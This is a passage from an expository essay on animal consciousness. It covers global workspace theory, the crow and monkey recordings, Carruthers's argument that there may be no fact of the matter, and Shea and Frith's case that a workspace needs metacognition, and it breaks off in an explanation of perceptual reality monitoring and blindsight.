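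These systems compete for attention, and the winner's content enters the workspace. In Dehaene's version, the workspace is a network of neurons with long-distance connections, especially in the prefrontal and parietal areas. A weak signal fades without activating the network. A strong enough signal causes ignition, in which activity across the network jumps and then sustains itself as distant areas keep exciting one another. The network then broadcasts the content back to the systems that supplied it and to many others, which philosophers call consumers. In humans, the consumers include systems for memory, reasoning, planning, decision-making and speech.

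Suppose a woman's nose detects smoke while she is reading. At first the signal might affect only the systems that process smells. Once her brain broadcasts it, she can say that she smells smoke, remember that she left the oven on, and decide to go to the kitchen. On this theory, the smell becomes conscious when it enters the workspace. The workspace is slow and handles little at once, but it lets her combine information from different systems to deal with a new situation.

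The main evidence comes from experiments that use methods such as masking or the attentional blink to present a stimulus that people sometimes see and sometimes don't. In the attentional blink, people often miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. Experimenters compare brain activity when people report the stimulus with activity when they don't. Philosophers mostly accept that this work reveals a broadcasting mechanism. They are less sure that only broadcast states are conscious, because people couldn't report an experience that never entered the workspace.

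To have a global workspace, an animal would need specialised systems that compete, a central network with connections to and from them, and a threshold that a signal must cross to enter. If Shea and Frith are right, it would also need some form of metacognition. Finally, it would need consumers to receive the broadcast, and the theory gives little guidance on which ones. Requiring all the consumers that humans have would exclude every other animal, since none has human language. But Birch points out that if any broadcast to any set of consumers were enough, very simple robots would be conscious.

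Birch doubts that research on humans can tell us where to draw the line between these extremes. We would first have to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious, which is what we wanted the theory to tell us. He therefore distinguishes two readings of the theory. On the cautious reading, it describes only how conscious and unconscious states differ in healthy adult humans and implies nothing about animals. On the ambitious reading, any global workspace makes its contents conscious, but we still don't know what counts as one. Most animal experiments can be relevant to the theory only on the ambitious reading.

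### Broadcasting in monkeys

The best evidence for broadcasting in another species comes from recordings in monkeys. *Consciousness without cortex* (Nieder, 2021) describes an experiment in which some stimuli were so faint that the monkeys didn't always notice them. Noticed and unnoticed stimuli both produced activity in two visual areas, V1 and V4, but only the noticed ones produced sudden, strong and lasting activity in the prefrontal cortex. This is what ignition should look like. The signal's presence in both the early visual areas and the prefrontal cortex is some evidence that it spread, though the recordings don't show how many other systems received it.

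A better-known study used behaviour alone. In *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) had 36 people look for a reward in one of two treasure chests on a screen. Before each choice, a star appeared on one side, and the reward was always in the chest on the other. When the star was easy to see, people quickly learned to choose the opposite chest. When it appeared for only 17 or 33 milliseconds before a mask covered it, people said they hadn't seen it, but they did worse than chance because it drew them towards the wrong chest.

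Rhesus monkeys showed the same reversal. They learned the task with visible stars, but with very brief ones they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time, and they didn't improve over hundreds of trials. *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys* reports seven experiments in all, and one of its tasks measured eye movements instead of choices. After a long cue on one side of the screen, monkeys were quick to look at a target on the other side. After a very brief cue they were slower than usual, as if the cue had drawn their attention to its own side. Ben-Haim and colleagues concluded that monkeys, like humans, have both conscious and unconscious vision.

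The psychologist Robert Hampton (2021), in *Animal consciousness*, accepted the similarity but not the conclusion. People can learn complex motor skills and the rules of an artificial grammar unconsciously, so he asked why they should need consciousness just to look away from a star. Without an answer, he argued, we can't infer that monkeys need it for this task either. He added that the study didn't establish a true double dissociation, which psychologists treat as strong evidence for two separate systems. That would have required two manipulations with opposite effects on two kinds of performance, but the study used a single kind of task and varied only how long the cue lasted.

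A longer cue is also a stronger signal, and might be easier to learn from for that reason alone. The experimenters told some human participants about the brief stars partway through the experiment. Many then reported seeing them, and did nearly as well as people who had seen the longer ones. So for humans, both noticing the star and how long it lasts seem to matter. But experimenters can't give a monkey the same instructions, so this control doesn't rule out signal strength alone as the explanation for monkeys.

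The results are compatible with broadcasting but don't show it. To choose the chest opposite the star, a monkey has to use the star's position to act against its first impulse. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, notes that this fits the idea that noticeable stimuli enter working memory, where they can help inhibit a reflex. But the task shows only that the information reached whatever system controls this one learned response, whereas a global workspace would make it available to many other systems.

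### Ignition in the crow brain

Birds are a harder test for the theory because they have no prefrontal cortex. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert recorded activity in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region near the back of the bird forebrain that does much of what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals.

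*Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons* (Wagener and Nieder, 2023) describes an experiment in which two carrion crows learned to report whether they had seen a grey square. On half the trials, the square appeared for 300 milliseconds, and it was sometimes so faint that the crow detected it only about half the time. After another two and a half seconds, a coloured cue told the crow how to answer. If the cue was red, the crow had to nod if it had seen the square and keep still if it hadn't. A blue cue reversed the rule. The crow therefore couldn't plan a movement before the cue appeared. The two birds completed 40,995 trials in 78 sessions.

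*The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021) reports that 262 of nearly 500 neurons responded differently depending on whether a square was present. Early activity mostly reflected how bright the square was, while later activity predicted what the crow was going to report. For identical squares at the threshold of visibility, the neurons active later responded differently depending on whether the crow would report a square. They also responded when the crow mistakenly reported a square that wasn't there. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* gives the timing for two example neurons, with the early response peaking about 225 milliseconds after the square appeared and the later one lasting from roughly 380 to 1,000 milliseconds.

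These two stages resemble the local processing and later ignition that global workspace theory predicts. But the crow study didn't test broadcasting, in which information reaches many regions, because its electrodes were all in one region. Nieder wrote that researchers will have to record from several parts of the bird brain at once to find out whether broadcasting happens there.

The results don't clearly favour global workspace theory over other theories either. On Lamme's theory, the later activity in the NCL could be a sign of "knowing". A crow that reported no square might still have experienced it in its visual areas, without being able to use that experience to answer.

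Wagener and Nieder reanalysed the recordings and found that some neurons became more active when the crow was going to report that there had been no square. One of their analyses included 41 of these "no" neurons and 21 "yes" neurons. They suggest that crows actively represent the experience of absence. Maldarelli and Güntürkün point out that this could challenge or expand workspace theory, since it would mean that the lack of a stimulus can also cause ignition. They note that absence mattered for the task because the crows had learned to report it.

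Gutfreund offers a simpler explanation for both kinds of neuron, arguing that the recordings reveal a perceptual decision, a choice about what the sensory evidence shows, which could happen without any experience. Any animal choosing between two responses to an ambiguous stimulus must represent its choice somewhere in its nervous system. If that were enough to show consciousness, almost every active animal would count as conscious. This interpretation fits a recent finding by Schmidbauer (2026), in *Neurons in the crow NCL accumulate evidence during rapid decision-making*, that neurons in the same brain region gather evidence for a choice. A brain needs to do this to make decisions whether or not it is conscious, although a decision system is also one of the systems that a workspace should supply with information.

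Other studies have looked for further parts of a workspace. The pigeon forebrain has a small set of hubs with dense links to one another and to more specialised regions, and the NCL is the largest of them. *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale* found that the crow NCL receives input from several senses and has connections running both to and from the arcopallium. A workspace needs this anatomy, but a connection between two regions doesn't show what information travels along it.

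Birds also show some evidence of selection and competition among signals. *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* (2025) reports recordings from 356 NCL neurons while cues told crows where to attend. The cues affected 56% of the neurons, most of which responded to where the cue appeared. Pigeons seem to switch between two interpretations of an ambiguous pattern of flashing lights, sometimes seeing horizontal movement and sometimes vertical. So bird brains appear to select among signals and settle on one interpretation at a time. A workspace would need to do this to choose what to broadcast, but a brain could do it without broadcasting the result.

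### Fish, insects and octopuses

The evidence from fish is anatomical. Maldarelli and Güntürkün discuss a proposal that the workspace of early vertebrates was the region corresponding to the mammalian hippocampus, and that the prefrontal cortex and other structures later took over this role. If so, a trout could have a global workspace without a cortex. The proposal relies on comparing brains across the main groups of jawed fishes, so it identifies where to look for broadcasting.

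For insects, the most developed case is still Barron and Klein's argument about the central complex, but it relies on Merker's theory. A structure can combine several senses to steer an animal without making the result available for many other purposes, as a workspace would. Güntürkün's remarks are more relevant to the workspace. He says researchers are finding patterns of connections in various invertebrates that could support the right kind of activity, and he suggests that the most basic form of consciousness might simply help an animal keep track of what matters at the moment. Insects also seem to switch between interpretations of ambiguous stimuli, as pigeons do, but competition between interpretations is only one part of what workspace theory requires.

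Octopuses are a common example of an invertebrate that may be conscious, and Ben-Haim and colleagues mention researchers who have argued for this from similarities in neuroanatomy. These similarities make a workspace possible, but they are weaker evidence of broadcasting than the recordings from crows, which at least show activity changing with what the animal reports.

### Is there a fact of the matter?

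Since giving up his higher-order theory, Carruthers has defended global workspace theory. He now thinks it explains human consciousness as well as his old theory did, and more simply. But he argues that if consciousness is nothing more than the global broadcasting of perceptual content, there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious.

Carruthers starts from the premise that consciousness is all-or-nothing. An experience can be faint or blurred, but a creature having a faint experience is still conscious. Broadcasting in humans is also all-or-nothing, because a signal either causes ignition or doesn't. Across species, however, workspaces resemble the human one to different degrees. One animal's workspace might broadcast to a good memory system and a poor planning system, another's might do the reverse, and neither might broadcast to anything like language. Since Carruthers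 thinks it makes no sense to call an animal partly conscious, he needs a way to decide how much resemblance is enough.

Dylan Black (2020) explains in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy, and the distribution of consciousness* that Carruthers considers and rejects several ways to decide which animals are conscious. One is to count an animal as conscious if its workspace is similar enough to ours overall. But we must decide whether supplying information to memory matters more than supplying it to reasoning or higher-order thought, and the animals that qualify depend on the weighting. Carruthers allows that a few species might qualify on any reasonable weighting, but suspects there are very few and perhaps none.

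Another option is to look for a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not we have a word for it. According to Simon, Carruthers considers whether a workspace gives a mind a "centre", letting its different systems coordinate around one set of representations. If consciousness were this centring, many animals would definitely be conscious. Carruthers replies that centring doesn't explain why consciousness seems so mysterious to us. He thinks it seems mysterious because the workspace makes our experiences available to higher-order thought. We can then form concepts of them, such as "this feeling", that have no obvious connection to anything in the brain.

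In his blog post *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers argues that we apply these concepts to our own experiences, and that nothing about how we use them determines how similar a salmon's states must be to ours for the concepts to apply. On his view, we could only stipulate a boundary, because even if we knew everything about how the salmon's mind works, there would be no further property left to find.

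A second argument concerns what would have to be true for the concept to apply to a goldfish. Carruthers suggests that we are asking whether the goldfish, if it had our ability to recognise experiences, would judge that some of its states were experiences. But giving it that ability would mean giving it something like a human workspace and the capacity to think about its own mind. The altered goldfish would then judge that it had experiences, whatever the original was like. There are also different ways of making the change, and a particular state might end up inside the workspace on one and outside it on another, so the question has no definite answer for that state.

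Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, raises two objections. The first objection is that Carruthers applies a double standard. Our ordinary concept of consciousness seems to imply that consciousness doesn't come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. Carruthers gives up the second implication but treats the first as immune to scientific discoveries, whereas Birch thinks science is more likely to change our minds about the first. If consciousness can come in degrees, an animal with part of a workspace could be conscious to some extent.

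Carruthers treats the two implications differently because he thinks each of us can tell from our own experience that consciousness is all-or-nothing, whereas our intuitions about other animals differ widely and have no such support. But our own experience can show at most that consciousness is all-or-nothing in humans, and the argument about salmon depends on its being all-or-nothing in salmon too.

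Birch's second objection is that consciousness may depend on a core broadcast mechanism that many animals definitely share. Speech and other human systems that use the broadcast would then be additions to this core, and an animal could be conscious without them. Nobody has yet found such a mechanism, but the recordings from monkeys and crows make it reasonable to look for one.

Carruthers could reply with the negative semantic argument. Even if neuroscientists found a core mechanism in humans, crows and trout, he could say that nothing in our use of "this feeling" determines whether the phrase refers to the core mechanism or to the full human network. We would then learn a lot about crows from the discovery, but not whether they are conscious.

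Whether this reply works depends on how concepts get their meaning. The word "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew water's chemical composition. Carruthers argues that concepts of experience are different, because we don't intend them to refer to a natural kind. Simon answers that a concept might refer to one anyway. According to one theory of meaning, reference magnetism, a concept refers to the most natural of the candidates that our use of it leaves open. If a core mechanism is the most natural candidate, there is a fact about whether trout are conscious, even if we don't know which mechanism it is.

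Black argues that Carruthers's reasoning would also undermine claims about human consciousness. Young children and people with some kinds of brain damage lack some of the consumers that healthy adults have, and Carruthers accepts that there may be no fact of the matter about whether they are conscious. Black thinks the problem extends to healthy adults, because they too differ in their abilities and nothing determines which differences matter. This step is less convincing, since healthy adults are so alike that they would all count as conscious on any reasonable weighting of their differences. Even without it, the conclusion about children is hard to accept.

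Black also points out that Carruthers's interpretation conflicts with how the theory's main supporters understand it. Baars and Dehaene think that other animals have a global workspace, and Dehaene relies heavily on animal studies to support the theory. If a workspace had to include abilities that only humans have, it would be hard to explain why recordings from monkeys should count as evidence for the theory.

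## Does a global workspace need metacognition?

Researchers have often treated global broadcasting and metacognition as separate capacities, so that a brain could have either without the other. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene and colleagues (2017) call them two types of computation that the word "consciousness" runs together. In *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith (2019) agreed that metacognition can happen without broadcasting, but argued that broadcasting can't happen without metacognition, because every representation in the workspace has a metacognitive component, such as a rating of confidence. Confidence here means a representation of how likely another representation is to be correct, and a brain can have it without any feeling of being sure.

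### Why a workspace would use confidence

Two people who make a judgement together do better if each tells the other how sure they are. Shea and Frith argue that the same is true of two systems inside one brain.

When a man decides whether to shake someone's hand, the system that controls his reaching estimates how easily he could do it, while another system estimates whether the other person expects a handshake. Each system handles a great deal of information but sends the workspace only a single best estimate. The workspace then has to weigh the two estimates to reach a decision, but they have no common unit, since one is about the position of a hand and the other about a person's expectations. Because each estimate is more or less reliable, confidence ratings give the workspace a common measure for comparing them.

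Confidence alone isn't enough for this. In another of Shea and Frith's examples, an uncle considers buying a chocolate bar for a nephew who is allergic to nuts. He is unsure whether the bar is free of nuts and quite sure that he would regret making the boy ill, so he doesn't buy it. The confidence ratings indicate how far to trust each piece of information, but he also needs some measure of how bad the illness would be.

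### A worked example

The benefit of tracking reliability is easiest to calculate when two sources estimate the same quantity. Suppose an owl sees and hears a mouse. From sight, it estimates that the mouse is 10 metres away, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical size of the error) of 1 metre. From hearing, it estimates 16 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Assume neither sense is biased and their errors are independent.

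The best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The variances are 1 and 4, so the inverses are 1 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives weights of 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for hearing:

- combined estimate: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2 metres
- variance: 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8

A plain average gives 13 metres, with a variance of 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from sight alone. So an owl that can't give less weight to a less reliable source would do better to ignore that source.

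The owl might not need to represent anything about its own senses to get the better result. If sight were always the more reliable sense, evolution or learning could simply fix the weights at 0.8 and 0.2. Fixed weights fail when conditions change. Suppose that at dusk the standard deviation of sight rises to 2 and that of hearing falls to 1, because the wood has gone quiet:

| Method | Variance by day | Variance at dusk |
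|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Fixed weights | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Weights that follow reliability | 0.8 | 0.8 |

To adjust the weights, the owl's brain must register how reliable each signal is on each occasion. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) explains how a brain could do this. A group of neurons might represent the length of a line by their average firing rate. The more their firing rates vary, the less reliable the average is, so the variance carries information about reliability even if the brain never uses it. Shea and colleagues say that once the brain uses the variance to decide how much weight to give the estimate, it represents the reliability of one of its own perceptions, which is metacognition.

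The owl could also reach the same answer if sight and hearing each supplied a probability for every possible distance to the mouse. If both sets form bell curves, multiplying them and rescaling gives a curve centred on 11.2 metres with a variance of 0.8. All of these probabilities are about the mouse's distance, not about the owl's own seeing or hearing.

Shea and Frith accept that representing probabilities isn't always metacognition, but their argument that the workspace needs metacognition depends on compression. If the workspace receives only the estimate "10 metres", without the spread of possibilities, it also needs a rating of how far to trust the process that produced the estimate. Such compression is plausible for humans, who usually see one state of affairs rather than a range of possible ones. Another animal whose workspace received the whole range could weigh its sources well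 without metacognition.

### What the argument leaves open

The word "needs" in Shea and Frith's title is stronger than their argument. They say that a system could reason and decide without tracking how reliable its signals are, but would make worse decisions. They expect a workspace to track reliability because computational models suggest that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and because the brain already weights signals by reliability when it combines vision with touch or controls a movement. That is a good reason to expect confidence ratings in a workspace as elaborate as ours, but an animal whose workspace received input from only a few systems, in stable conditions, might do nearly as well with fixed weights. According to global workspace theory, that animal would still be conscious, because its brain would still broadcast information.

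Shea and Frith also distinguish their view from higher-order thought theory. They contrast saying that John is uncertain with saying that he is sure Tehran is Iran's capital. Both statements describe John's state of mind, but only the second repeats what he believes. Higher-order thought theory requires something like the second statement, a state that represents again what another state is about. A confidence rating is more like the first statement. The brain can mark a perception of a red berry as reliable without representing the red or the berry again. Nor does it seem to need a concept of seeing to do this, and the lack of such concepts was the main reason for thinking that few animals have higher-order thoughts.

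### Evidence from people

Shea and Frith draw some of their evidence from people's reports of their own confidence. In tests of visual working memory, confidence tends to rise and fall with accuracy, which suggests that people remember both an item and how precise their memory of it is. When a stimulus influences people without their noticing it, their confidence is sometimes unrelated to their accuracy.

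Recordings of brain activity suggest that people work out these ratings even when no experimenter asks for them. About a tenth of a second after someone makes a mistake, electrodes over the front of the head pick up a characteristic signal. It appears even if nobody has asked for a confidence judgement, provided that the person consciously saw the stimulus.

If people use the workspace to rate their confidence, other tasks that use it should interfere with those ratings. Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, asked people to make visual judgements while also doing a memory task. When people had to manipulate the remembered items and not just hold them in mind, their confidence became a poorer guide to whether their visual judgements were right, although the judgements were as accurate as before.

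Later results are mixed. In the four experiments of *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm*, 87 people judged both the colour and the direction of moving dots. Doing both tasks at once made their judgements less accurate but didn't make them any worse at assessing their accuracy. In *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm*, people tracked a target, made visual judgements and did a demanding memory task with sounds. Multitasking made them less aware of how well they were doing on all three tasks, and the drop in their performance didn't explain this.

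Both results might fit Shea and Frith's hypothesis, because the memory task required people to keep updating what they had in mind, and the judgements about dots may not have required this. But this explanation came after the results were known. Shea and Frith also concede that their prediction about mental load isn't very specific, since load affects many aspects of performance.

These findings make it likely that broadcasting and confidence occur together in humans. They are much weaker evidence about other species, whose brains might have one without the other. Shea and Frith also point to Brodmann area 10, at the very front of the brain, which seems to be involved both in judging confidence and in passing information into working memory. This area contributes to confidence judgements in macaques too, but it has expanded more in humans than any other part of the frontal cortex.

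### Lean and rich metacognition

Shea and Frith's argument could change estimates about animals in either direction. If a workspace needs a kind of metacognition that few animals have, few animals have a workspace. But if we have good evidence that crows have a workspace, the same argument is a reason to think they have metacognition.

The answer depends largely on the kind of metacognition. Shea and colleagues (2014) distinguish a lean kind from a rich kind. Lean metacognition is automatic and can be unconscious. The owl would be using it when its brain gave less weight to sight at dusk. Humans have it too, and sometimes slow down after mistakes they haven't noticed. Shea and colleagues attribute it to a wide range of animals, including monkeys, rats and pigeons, and suggest that simple learning from rewards could produce it.

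Rich metacognition uses working memory and allows a person to think or say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful". Shea and colleagues suggest that its purpose is cooperation. Each brain can use its own signals of reliability directly but has no access to another brain's, so a hunter with a clear view of a rabbit has to tell his companion so. Shea and colleagues think that only humans are likely to have rich metacognition.

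If a workspace needs only lean metacognition, the requirement rules out few animals that might otherwise qualify. If it needs rich metacognition, only humans are likely to have a workspace, and global workspace theory becomes about as restrictive as Carruthers's old higher-order theory.

The metacognition in Shea and Frith's 2019 argument falls somewhere between lean and rich. They say that the confidence rating must itself be globally available, because the processes that weigh evidence and make decisions have to use it. Lean metacognition doesn't guarantee this, since it can stay within one part of the brain. But the workspace could use a rating that the animal can't put into words, so the rating needn't be rich in every respect.

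The two papers also conflict. The 2014 paper allows that other animals might have working memory and selective attention without any metacognitive information in them. This combination seems like a workspace, or much of one, without confidence ratings. The 2019 hypothesis implies that no such workspace exists.

Shea and Frith later worked with Cecilia Heyes and others on *Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang et al., 2020), which argues that people learn much of their explicit metacognition from other people. The paper uses "explicit" for metacognition that is conscious and uses working memory. For instance, a coach might teach an athlete to interpret her racing heart as excitement rather than as a sign that she is unprepared. The paper leaves open whether explicit metacognition requires language.

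If a workspace depended on skills that children learn from adults, newborn babies would have no workspace, and according to global workspace theory they wouldn't be conscious. More plausibly, a confidence rating can influence an individual's decisions before that individual has learned what the rating means. In that case, many animals could have the ratings that Shea and Frith's argument requires.

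Shea and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help settle this. Researchers would first train an animal to bet on its own decisions, then reverse the rule so that betting paid off when the decision was probably wrong. If low confidence and caution are linked automatically, the animal should struggle to learn the new rule. If it did learn the rule, that would suggest it can use its confidence flexibly, as a workspace should allow.

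### Do first-order theories turn into higher-order ones?

Shea and Frith concluded only that one first-order theory should include metacognition. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb goes further in *The collapse argument* (2017). He claims that the leading first-order theories are really higher-order theories if they explain consciousness in mental terms, for instance by saying that a conscious state is available for reasoning. His argument doesn't apply to Lamme's theory, which explains consciousness by feedback between neurons.

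Gottlieb treats availability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile because of its structure, so something about a conscious state should also make it available. Suppose a woman sees traffic and uses what she sees to decide whether to cross the road. Gottlieb thinks the most plausible explanation of why she can use it is that she is aware of seeing the traffic. If so, a state is available because its subject is aware of it, and the transitivity principle says that subjects are aware of their conscious states.

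A first-order theorist can answer that the woman uses information about the traffic, not about her own seeing. That information might be available simply because her visual system is connected to the systems that plan her movements. Gottlieb replies that awareness of a mental state could turn out to consist in such connections. That is possible, but he would have to show that it does.

Gottlieb also considers global workspace theory, which implies that people can report their conscious states. He argues that nobody can report a state without being aware of it. This is true of the report "I see a star", but it is less clear for "there is a star", which is about the sky rather than the speaker's state.

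Gottlieb recognises that many conscious animals presumably can't report anything, but he answers that being able to report is incidental to being conscious. If people who can report their conscious states are aware of them, this is some evidence that animals are aware of theirs too. But people might be aware of their states only because they have learned to report them. If Gottlieb is right, awareness of one's own mental states is as widespread as consciousness, so his argument doesn't reduce the number of conscious animals.

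Gottlieb's argument against Tye depends on what makes a state "poised" to affect beliefs and desires. He suggests that it is attention, either to the thing perceived or to the perception itself. Tye can't choose the first option, because he accepts that blindsight patients can attend to things they don't consciously see. The second option requires some awareness of the perception, so Tye's theory becomes a higher-order one. Tye could avoid this conclusion by denying that attention makes a state poised. Gottlieb also allows that some new first-order theory might not turn into a higher-order one.

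Gottlieb's definition of a higher-order theory is also unusually broad. It includes any theory on which people are in some way aware of their conscious states, even if they don't represent those states. A theory could therefore become higher-order in his sense without requiring anything more of an animal.

### The workspace theorists' reply

Supporters of global workspace theory have replied to Shea and Frith that metacognition was always part of the theory. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that Baars described two kinds in 1988. In conscious metacognition, people think about their own experiences, as when editing something they have written. In unconscious metacognition, specialised systems monitor the workspace and interrupt if they find a problem. For example, someone might be conscious of a bush in bright sun while an unconscious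 snake detector distinguishes a real snake from the shadow of a branch.

Baars and colleagues make a weaker claim than Shea and Frith. They say that a workspace makes metacognition possible, whereas Shea and Frith say that everything in the workspace carries a metacognitive component. The snake detector isn't a clear case of metacognition, because it detects a snake rather than a mental process.

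Baars and colleagues also argue that people completely absorbed in an activity have experiences with very little conscious metacognition. This would be a problem for a theory that required people to reflect on their experiences, but not for Shea and Frith's, because a climber can rely more on a firm-looking handhold than on a doubtful one without reflecting on how sure she is.

Some workspace theorists have since moved closer to Shea and Frith. In a discussion of machines, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that a workspace should provide self-monitoring as well as global availability. But they still hold that for humans and other animals, being conscious of something is information entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less".

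### How much of the distinction is left?

Birch used Shea and Frith's argument to support his claim that the distinction between first-order and higher-order theories is too blurred to be very useful. Whether the distinction is too blurred depends on what we use it for.

According to Gottlieb, the transitivity principle can mean only that people are aware of all their conscious states, or it can mean that this awareness makes those states conscious. Shea and Frith's argument supports something like the first reading, at least for workspaces that function well. It doesn't support the second, because a workspace theorist can say that broadcasting makes a state conscious and that the confidence rating merely accompanies it.

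Many higher-order theorists also require more than a rating. Gottlieb (2020) explains in *Reply to Commentators* that they think a person must be aware of *herself* as being in the state. A rating attached to a perception needn't represent a self. Gottlieb also withdraws his earlier claim that the two camps disagree only about words. He now thinks they disagree about whether someone who has an experience must be aware of being in that state.

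The disagreement could affect which animals count as conscious. Suppose a crow's brain broadcasts what the crow sees but doesn't monitor it at all. The crow is conscious according to global workspace theory but not according to any higher-order theory. A fish's brain might instead rate the reliability of its perceptions but never broadcast them. Global workspace theory implies that such a fish is not conscious, while a higher-order theory that requires only a simple monitor might imply that it is.

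So the distinction still marks a disagreement about what makes a state conscious, but it is a poor guide to how many animals a theory counts as conscious. Some higher-order theories require an animal to think about itself, while others might require only a signal of reliability, which even a pigeon's brain may be able to compute.

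## How does perceptual reality monitoring work, and what does it require?

Perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM) is a higher-order theory, but it requires much less of the monitoring state than Rosenthal's or Carruthers's theory does. Lau set it out in his 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, and Matthias Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* describes the mechanism step by step.

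The theory starts from a problem for any brain that relies on its senses. Neurons that respond to a thing also fire when the thing isn't there. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire by chance, and can do so as fast as when a face is in view. Memory can have a similar effect. If a woman remembers five objects for ten seconds after they disappear, researchers can still work out from activity in her visual areas what the objects were and where they appeared. If she expects to see a dog, neurons that represent dogs may fire before one appears.

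It would be a mistake for her to believe what these neurons represent. But their activity can closely resemble the activity that a real face or dog would cause, so her brain needs a way to give similar signals different effects on what she believes. PRM posits that a mechanism between perception and belief, the discriminator, does this. According to the theory, the discriminator also explains why some perceptions are conscious and others aren't.

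### How the discriminator sorts signals

Some signals never reach the discriminator, because they are too weak or brief, or because they come from cells not directly connected to it, such as those in the retina. Of the signals that do reach it, some have causes in the outside world, while others come from noise or from processes such as memory and imagination. The discriminator has to stop internal signals from affecting belief and behaviour in the way that signals from the world should.

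Michel thinks the discriminator's most important cue is the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far current activity rises above the usual level of noise. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 128 Hakwan Lau* (2022), Lau gave the example of neurons tuned to red that are firing 50 times a second. If that is about their usual rate, the discriminator should treat the activity as noise, and the person should have no experience of red. The discriminator therefore needs an estimate of the usual rate. Michel thinks it probably relies on fixed assumptions about noise, because tracking the noise in every part of the visual system would be too hard.

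Strength can't be the only cue, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects, as the 2026 article *Imagery* points out. Control is another cue. If a picture in someone's mind changes when she wants it to, she is probably producing it herself. But she also controls much of what she perceives by moving her eyes, and some mental images appear without her wanting them. Predictability may help with these involuntary images, which, like noise, are usually less predictable than signals from outside.

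The brain has to tell imagination from perception because it uses the same perceptual system for both. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that sharing the system is more efficient than having a separate one for imagination. For example, a man who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door needs everything his perceptual system has learned about how objects look as they turn. A separate imagination system would have to duplicate all of this. Copying only the image of the couch wouldn't help, just as a photograph of a video game can't be used to find out what happens next in the game.

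They also consider whether the brain could recognise imagination by its lack of sensory detail. This would often work, since the man doesn't need to imagine the couch's colour. But people sometimes need the details. After food poisoning, for example, recalling exactly how the meal tasted helps them avoid similar foods. They conclude that the brain must weigh several cues flexibly. An earlier review, Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming's *Perceptual reality monitoring* (2022), also found no single factor that marks a signal as real. This argument applies only to animals that imagine things with their perceptual systems, whereas noise affects every nervous system.

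### A pointer and a mark

The discriminator's output has two parts. One is a pointer, which in computer science is a symbol that gives the location of some information without containing it. Suppose an editor leaves the printer a note that reads "Folder 12: print today". The printer can use the note to find the story in folder 12, but the note doesn't contain the story, and its wording would be the same whatever the story was about.

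The other part marks the signal's status, like the words "print today". Suppose some neurons at address 101 represent a red dot. Michel phrases the output as "101 reflects the world as it is right now". For an imagined dot, it might be "101 is internally generated". The reference to the present matters because a memory of a red dot may be accurate about the world a minute ago.

The output contains only the address, so the visual areas hold the brain's only representation of the red, and other systems use the address to reach it. Lau locates the discriminator in the prefrontal cortex, so recordings from there should show whether a person consciously sees something, but not necessarily what she sees.

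When the output reaches the system that forms beliefs, that system looks up the address, and the person becomes strongly disposed to believe there is a red dot in front of her. The disposition remains even if someone she trusts tells her there is no dot, just as a visual illusion still looks convincing to people who know how it works. Lau calls this "assertoric force". According to PRM, a sensory state is conscious when the discriminator sends a pointer to it to the belief system. If the discriminator fails to register the state, the person may still see the dot unconsciously, but she has no inclination to believe it is there.

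Perceptual reality monitoring (PRM) explains why a state is conscious but not why it feels the way it does. Lau and Michel explain the feel with quality space theory, which Rosenthal helped to develop. On this theory, red looks the way it does because of how easily the subject can tell it from orange, green and every other colour. Similar colours activate overlapping groups of neurons, so they have similar addresses. Lau compares this to a dictionary, in which a word's page number gives a rough idea of its spelling. The discriminator could therefore have some information about how similar two colours are without copying the representation of either. Lau thinks that a creature whose species had never seen any colour but red wouldn't experience red as a colour, and would see only a flash of light. PRM doesn't depend on quality space theory, and Michel says it is compatible with other theories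 of how experiences feel.

### Blindsight

Signal detection theory, a standard way of modelling perceptual decisions, shows how a discriminator that relies on fixed assumptions could go wrong. Suppose noise in a healthy visual system has an average strength of 0, signals from real stimuli have an average strength of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Because the two overlap, no cut-off separates them perfectly. If noise and real signals are equally common, the best cut-off, or criterion, is 1, halfway between the averages. The discriminator then marks 84% of real signals and 16% of noise as real.

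Damage to the primary visual cortex greatly reduces activity in the visual system, both when there is a stimulus and when there isn't. Suppose noise still averages 0 but real signals now average only 0.8, and both standard deviations fall to 0.4. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, a stimulus appears in one of two intervals and the patient has to say which. She doesn't need a criterion for this, because she can choose the interval with the stronger activity. How often she is right depends on the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a quantity called *d′*:

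- before the damage: *d′* = 2 ÷ 1 = 2
- after the damage: *d′* = 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2
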